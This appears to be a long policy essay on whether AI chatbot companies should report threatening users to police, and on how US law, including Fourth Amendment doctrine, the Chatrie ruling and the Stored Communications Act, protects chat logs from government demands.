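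Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, they refer 648 planners to the police, along with about 8,000 people who were planning nothing. Only about 7.5% of the referrals are correct. The reviewers have also read the chats of roughly 800,000 harmless people, and 152 planners still go unreported.

For half the referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to dismiss all but about one in 1,200 false flags. That may be possible when most are obviously fiction or jokes. It is harder when the user is angry and frightening but has no plan.

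OpenAI made only a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, so it must either flag far fewer people than in the example or review them much more strictly. But no one can tell from the low number of referrals how many were right.

One could also accept the invented figures, which amount to about twelve mistaken referrals for each correct one, and still favour reporting, because a mass shooting is far worse than twelve awkward conversations with a police officer. This is a good reply if the conversations are merely awkward and the police have time for them. German told The Star that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that is not "timely, relevant and actionable".

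Companies could spare some innocent people a police visit by investigating users before reporting them, but they would have to look into those people's lives. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, says that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to act. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. The police can check criminal records and talk to neighbours, which a chatbot company generally can't do. But they can do this only after the company has handed over the user's name and chats.

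### Harm to the person reported

A mistaken referral can be very dangerous when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. Critics of OpenAI's policy pointed to Alex Taylor, whom police killed in 2025. Taylor, who had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, had formed a delusional attachment to a ChatGPT persona and threatened OpenAI's staff before police shot him during a violent episode, according to the OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025). The OECD's summary does not attribute the police response to a report from OpenAI, so the case is evidence that sending armed police to people in crisis is dangerous, whoever calls them.

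OpenAI's policy of not reporting self-harm cases to the police avoids some of this danger, but many people who threaten others are also suicidal. Mother Jones describes suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings. Sending trained crisis workers instead of the police would help in some cases, although few people would want them to face an armed attacker alone.

Anthropic's handling of a Florida user in 2026 contrasts with the Tumbler Ridge case. A woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic's software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

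Anthropic may have prevented a shooting, or it may have exposed someone to a felony conviction for violent thoughts that she never meant to act on or show to anyone. Wilkins mentions no weapon and no evidence from outside the chats, whereas the Florida analyst had already been harassing his former girlfriend. Prosecutors do not have to prove that she would have carried out an attack, so a conviction would not show that the referral stopped one.

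Reporting may also deter people from seeking help. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* reports that researchers found people use chatbots to voice shame, grief and anxiety that they feel unable to share elsewhere. These users have something to lose, but the finding does not show how many would stop confiding in a chatbot because of a small risk of a police visit. A policy cannot deter people who don't know about it, and the Florida woman was apparently unaware that employees could read her chats. The effect should grow as more arrests make the news.

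If it does grow, it will also weaken the safety case. Specialists in preventing attacks rely on "leakage", attackers' tendency to reveal their intentions beforehand. Mother Jones notes that chatbots may give companies an unusually good view of it. But people who know that the company reports threats can lie about their purpose or switch to a model on their own computer, and careful planners would be the first to do so.

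### Whether a duty to report would make companies government agents

Zadig objects to mandatory reporting on Fourth Amendment grounds. If the law made companies government agents, their scanning would amount to a warrantless search of millions of people, and a court could exclude the evidence. Zadig told The Star that a reporting duty could "make things potentially worse" because it could endanger investigations that companies now conduct lawfully.

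The best reply is that a law can require providers to report what they find without requiring them to search. US law already does this for child sexual abuse material, and federal appeals courts have generally declined to treat providers that search for it voluntarily as government agents. A similar law for threats of violence could probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge.

Requiring companies to report what they know might not achieve much, however, because they can escape the duty by learning less about what users write. This could easily happen with OpenAI's business plans, which Mother Jones describes. They have more than nine million users, and their terms largely keep chats away from OpenAI's staff. An AI industry source called such accounts "a total blind spot". To close that gap, legislators would have to require scanning, and Zadig's objection would then apply in full.

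Threats are also harder to define than illegal images. Software can recognise a known image, but even experienced reviewers can disagree about whether a violent story describes a real plan. If a law punished companies for failing to report what they "knew", they would be unsure what counted as knowing, and reporting would be the safer choice.

Like the Fourth Amendment in the United States, Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. Polsky's worry about companies working for the government therefore raises a similar question in Canada.

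### Proposals for more reporting, and a middle way

Marple wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. His best argument is that companies have a conflict of interest. A referral can reveal that the chatbot gave a would-be attacker useful ideas, so a company has a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to the user's privacy. A legal duty to report would make keeping quiet riskier for the company.

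A penalty for failing to report would also change how reviewers treat doubtful cases. If fear of it led reviewers in the invented example to keep 99% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, they would refer about 65 more planners and about 72,000 more people who were planning nothing. The share of correct referrals would fall below 1%. Banks already have this problem, because they can be penalized for failing to file a report but risk very little by filing a needless one. A bank's report also usually ends up in a database, whereas police have to visit someone in response to a report of a planned shooting.

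On 3 December 2026, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and seven other companies. The prosecutors asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They are asking companies to change their policies and have not proposed a statute. They also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, although OpenAI said in April that it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

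Including crisis teams is an improvement on sending only the police. Some of the prosecutors' other requests, such as blocking advice on untraceable guns, would not require a report. The prosecutors also want the chatbot to enter a crisis protocol when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, and the user could not undo it by calling the conversation role play. This would stop an obvious trick, but it would also trigger the protocol for novelists, which could add to the false alarms.

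New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a narrower approach in a report that the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises. Providers would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and only after a person had reviewed them. They would have discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some people in crisis to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. They would have to publish a policy for escalating violent cases and follow it in good faith, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

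This deals fairly well with the government-agent problem and reduces the pressure to report every doubtful chat. It might not have changed what happened in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's reviewers did not think they had found credible and imminent planning, and the word "specific" makes the centre's test stricter than OpenAI's current, more flexible one. OpenAI could still have used its discretion to report her, as it could have in 2025.

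Geist wants the law to start by making companies publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their reports to the police, and to impose uniform rules later if those standards prove too strict. This modest demand would be useful whichever side is right about mandatory reporting. The totals would be much more useful if they included how many referrals the police found to be baseless, because people could then argue about real error rates instead of invented ones.

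## Objections to government use of chat logs

The Fourth Amendment may protect users when the government demands their chats, and EFF argued in December 2025 that it does. The amendment gives users little protection when a provider reports them on its own initiative.

### EFF's case for a warrant

EFF argues that the Fourth Amendment protects the content of chatbot conversations, as it does the content of letters and emails, because they are private communications. Someone may ask a chatbot how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship, and a single thread can reveal as much as a diary.

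It then argues that users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats even though a company holds them. Under the test courts usually apply, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person keeps private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A search generally requires a warrant. To get one, the government has to show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and describe specifically what it wants to search. EFF says bulk demands often don't meet these requirements.

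EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, to tell users about a demand before complying so that users can contest it themselves, and to regularly publish how many demands they receive and how many of those are bulk orders.

EFF says Fourth Amendment protection for chatbot histories "already exists". That may prove right, but it overstates how settled the law was. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those histories. EFF also says the Fourth Amendment protects search queries, but state courts are divided on that. Colorado's Supreme Court has ruled that Google searches are private and Pennsylvania's has ruled that they are not, according to *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the National Association of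 Criminal Defense Lawyers. It may therefore matter whether a judge thinks a chat is more like an email or a search.

### Reverse searches

In a reverse search, police use a company's records to find a suspect, rather than starting with a suspect and looking for evidence about that person, as they usually do. They use geofence warrants to get data on every phone that was near a crime scene, and keyword warrants to get the accounts of everyone who searched for a certain phrase, such as the address of a house that later burned down. Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law specialist at Stanford, points out that the people who searched for that address could include the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver (Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*).

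These demands can multiply quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In July 2025, Google began storing the location data on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Pfefferkorn asks what OpenAI could change so that it would also be unable to comply. OpenAI has said it is developing client-side encryption, which might help, depending on what exceptions the company makes.

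In a reverse search of prompts, police would demand that a provider identify everyone who asked its chatbot about a particular subject. After a poisoning, for example, they might ask who had typed questions about the poison. The results could include the poisoner, along with crime novelists, chemistry students and parents whose toddler might have swallowed it. Police would also learn more about each person than they would from a keyword search, because people tell chatbots why they are asking.

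The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data was much narrower. In September 2025, Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT conversations, which were unrelated to the crime, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified the unknown user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's responses. It ordered OpenAI to provide his name, internet addresses, session histories and other identifying information for April 2025. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

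Forbes, which broke the story, called the warrant the first public example of a "reverse AI prompt request", in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The label is technically right because nobody knew whose account it was, but investigators already had good reason to suspect the person who typed the prompt, and the long responses made it very unlikely that they would get the wrong account. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited, and reports that EFF's Jennifer Lynch made the same point while urging AI companies to collect less data.

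The case's more worrying implication is that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that typed something similar. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) says a demand must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn reads this as ruling out a demand for everyone who entered a given prompt. The policy is a useful ground for refusing, but it cannot override a court order, so OpenAI might have to fight the order before a judge, which is why EFF's first promise matters.

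### Whether chats stay private when a company holds them

The main legal threat to EFF's argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Chatbot users give their messages to a company, so a broad version of the doctrine would let the government obtain chats without a warrant, unless a statute required one.

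Courts have not applied the doctrine that broadly to email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to get them. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, a guide for defence lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) treat this ruling as the most direct support for protecting chats, because people also write prompts and entrust them to a provider.

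The comparison with email is good but imperfect, because a chatbot provider receives and answers the user's message instead of carrying it to someone else. The government could argue that a ChatGPT user deals with OpenAI much as a customer deals with a bank. *Warshak* also binds only federal courts in the Sixth Circuit's four states.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026 makes that argument harder for the government. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant to get Google's location data for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named the three, including Okello Chatrie.

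The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining this data was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records are extremely revealing and people do not really "share" them with Google in the ordinary sense. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. EFF, which had joined a brief in the case, celebrated the ruling in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026).

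The ruling was a victory for EFF's reasoning, but the holding covers only location data, and the opinion never mentions chatbots. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine". He also feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually require a warrant for every kind of digital surveillance. If he is right, the requirement would probably soon extend to chats.

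Jake Laperruque, deputy director of CDT's Security and Surveillance Project, and the privacy lawyer Katelyn Ringrose analyzed the decision in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026). They draw two questions from the ruling: how sensitive the data is, and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company itself to see or use it.

Chats are clearly sensitive. The question about sharing is harder, because chatbot users do want the company's model to process their messages. But wanting an answer from software doesn't mean wanting employees, let alone the police, to read the conversation. The majority also said that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and asking a chatbot a question is now ordinary phone use. EFF's argument is stronger, though a lower court could still limit *Chatrie* to location data.

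### When a reverse warrant would be valid

Even if obtaining chats is a search, a judge can authorise it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found it invalid at least in its later stages, because it let the police choose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. In 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", an open-ended warrant of the kind the Fourth Amendment forbids.

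Laperruque and Ringrose describe several rules that courts could adopt. The strictest would require probable cause that everyone inside the geofence had committed the crime, which would rule out most such warrants. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser rule, under which everyone inside would have to be either a suspect or a likely witness. Courts could also judge each warrant on its facts.

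The government would probably find Kavanaugh's rule harder to meet when searching prompts than when searching location data, because a bystander near a robbery may have seen the robber, while someone who asked ChatGPT about the same poison as the culprit has usually witnessed nothing. A judge deciding case by case might still approve a search for a long and unusual phrase that the culprit was known to have typed. The law therefore supports EFF's claim that bulk demands "often" fail, but not a much stronger one.

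Laperruque and Ringrose list reverse searches of AI prompts among the techniques that *Chatrie* leaves unsettled. They also warn that agencies can avoid courts by buying data from brokers, and they want Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. Their warning mainly concerns location data, but the proposed sale of Character.AI shows that chats can also pass to a new owner. Laperruque published the article under his own name, so it is good evidence of thinking at CDT but not a formal position of the organisation.

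### Whether the terms of service weaken users' privacy

OpenAI tells users that it scans chats and may report some of them to the police. The government could argue that users who accept this cannot reasonably expect privacy.

Alito made a similar argument in *Chatrie*. Google had told users that it might use their location data for advertising and share it with law enforcement, so in his view they took that risk. The majority disagreed, partly because the prompt to turn on the service left out how often and how precisely Google would record users' locations and how the data might reach the government. That reason would be weaker if a chatbot provider explained its practices clearly. It would be perverse for users to lose constitutional protection because a company was honest with them, and the majority's broader point about ordinary phone use should usually prevent that.

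Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. He noted that Google's terms called it "your" information and let users edit, export and delete it. He wrote that giving your car keys to a valet does not make the car any less yours. Under this approach, terms that let users control their chats would help them argue that the chats are their property, even if the same terms allowed the provider to scan for abuse.

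Laperruque moderated a panel on police demands for chats at a privacy conference in Washington on 31 March 2026. The speakers were Pfefferkorn, Ringrose and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the conference listing, IAPP's *The Legal Landscape for Law Enforcement Demands for User AI Prompts* (2026). They argued that the police generally need a warrant, partly because chats may reveal even more than location does, but cautioned that the design of a service could affect whether one is required. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, gives the example of a user who relies on outside plug-ins or layers of AI agents, which may expose the data to many companies. Such sharing could seriously weaken EFF's argument as people let chatbots handle their email and shopping.

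### The ruling on Claude and lawyer-client privilege

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a financial executive, Bradley Heppner, could not keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. Heppner had asked Claude about possible defences to fraud charges, and he later claimed that lawyer-client privilege protected the conversations. The judge rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it, TechSpot reports.

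A chat's lack of legal privilege does not mean that the government can take it without a warrant. Privilege can keep a conversation out of prosecutors' hands even when they have a valid warrant, but it covers very few conversations. The Fourth Amendment governs how the government gets evidence. A letter to a friend has no privilege, but the police still generally need a warrant to search your desk for it.

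Prosecutors may nevertheless try to use the ruling against users' privacy. In a separate case, *United States v. Kim*, they argued that users have no reasonable expectation of confidentiality in chatbot exchanges, and the judge in Heppner's case had reached the same conclusion, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. But confidentiality for the purposes of privilege is a stricter test than privacy, so chats that fail it may still be private. The government also had a warrant in *Kim*, which the court refused to quash in June 2026, though it left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular items later.

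### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chats

A statute could protect chats even if the constitutional argument failed, and Pfefferkorn thinks the Stored Communications Act already does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Pfefferkorn concludes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both prompts and a chatbot's answers are therefore the "contents" of communications under the Act.

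Federal investigators seem to agree. The affidavit for the Sherlock Holmes warrant cites the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. The FBI also got a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so outsiders can't tell whether it relied on the Act.

The conference panel also thought the Act probably applies, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated. Congress wrote them with email and remote data storage in mind.

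Even if the Act applies, it offers less protection than EFF wants. It does not require courts to exclude evidence the government obtained by violating it. Its text also allows the government to get some content without a warrant, which is why the Sixth Circuit held part of it unconstitutional in *Warshak*. The Act is a useful backup, but users would still need the constitutional rule.

### How often governments obtain chats

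The number of accounts affected is still small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed to governments the content of 84 accounts, about one for every ten million weekly users, and other data, such as names and payment details, for 307 accounts. It produced content in response to 62 of 75 requests, but produced data in response to only one of ten emergency requests.

Government requests are also growing fast. A year earlier, OpenAI had disclosed content from only 17 accounts. Requests for content then nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, though OpenAI's transparency page does not yet list how many accounts it disclosed content from in response. Anthropic reported no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

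EFF asks companies to count bulk orders separately, but neither company does. OpenAI's figures suggest that it did not hand over chats in response to a large bulk order in late 2025. If each of the 62 successful requests for content covered at least one account that no other request did, no single request can have covered more than 23 accounts. By the same calculation, a single request for names and other non-content data could have covered as many as 162 accounts, which is less reassuring. Demands under national security law are even harder to assess, because OpenAI reports them only as a range, from 0 to 249.

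OpenAI comes close to making the promise EFF wants about notifying users. It tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency, and it tells them once a secrecy order expires. Anthropic also notifies users, but does not state in its report that it does so before disclosure. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects overly broad requests, a commitment missing from OpenAI's policy. Neither company promises in these documents to fight bulk orders in court.

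EFF praised OpenAI for being explicit that it insists on a warrant and said Anthropic could be more precise about whether it does. That assessment still seems fair, because OpenAI requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" from US authorities before it discloses content, whereas Anthropic's report says only that a search warrant "may request" content.

Police can often get chats more easily from users' own devices. In *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, reprinted in the Daily Herald, The Washington Post reported finding a dozen court cases in two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts, many of them taken from users' devices. The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

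One of those cases involved damage to 17 cars in a car park at Missouri State University. A student, Ryan Schaefer, agreed to let officers search his phone, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that when police ask to search a phone, "most people consent". In other cases, an opponent in a civil lawsuit obtained the chats as evidence, which does not require a warrant either. EFF's three promises would not have helped these users, because nobody had to ask the AI company for anything.
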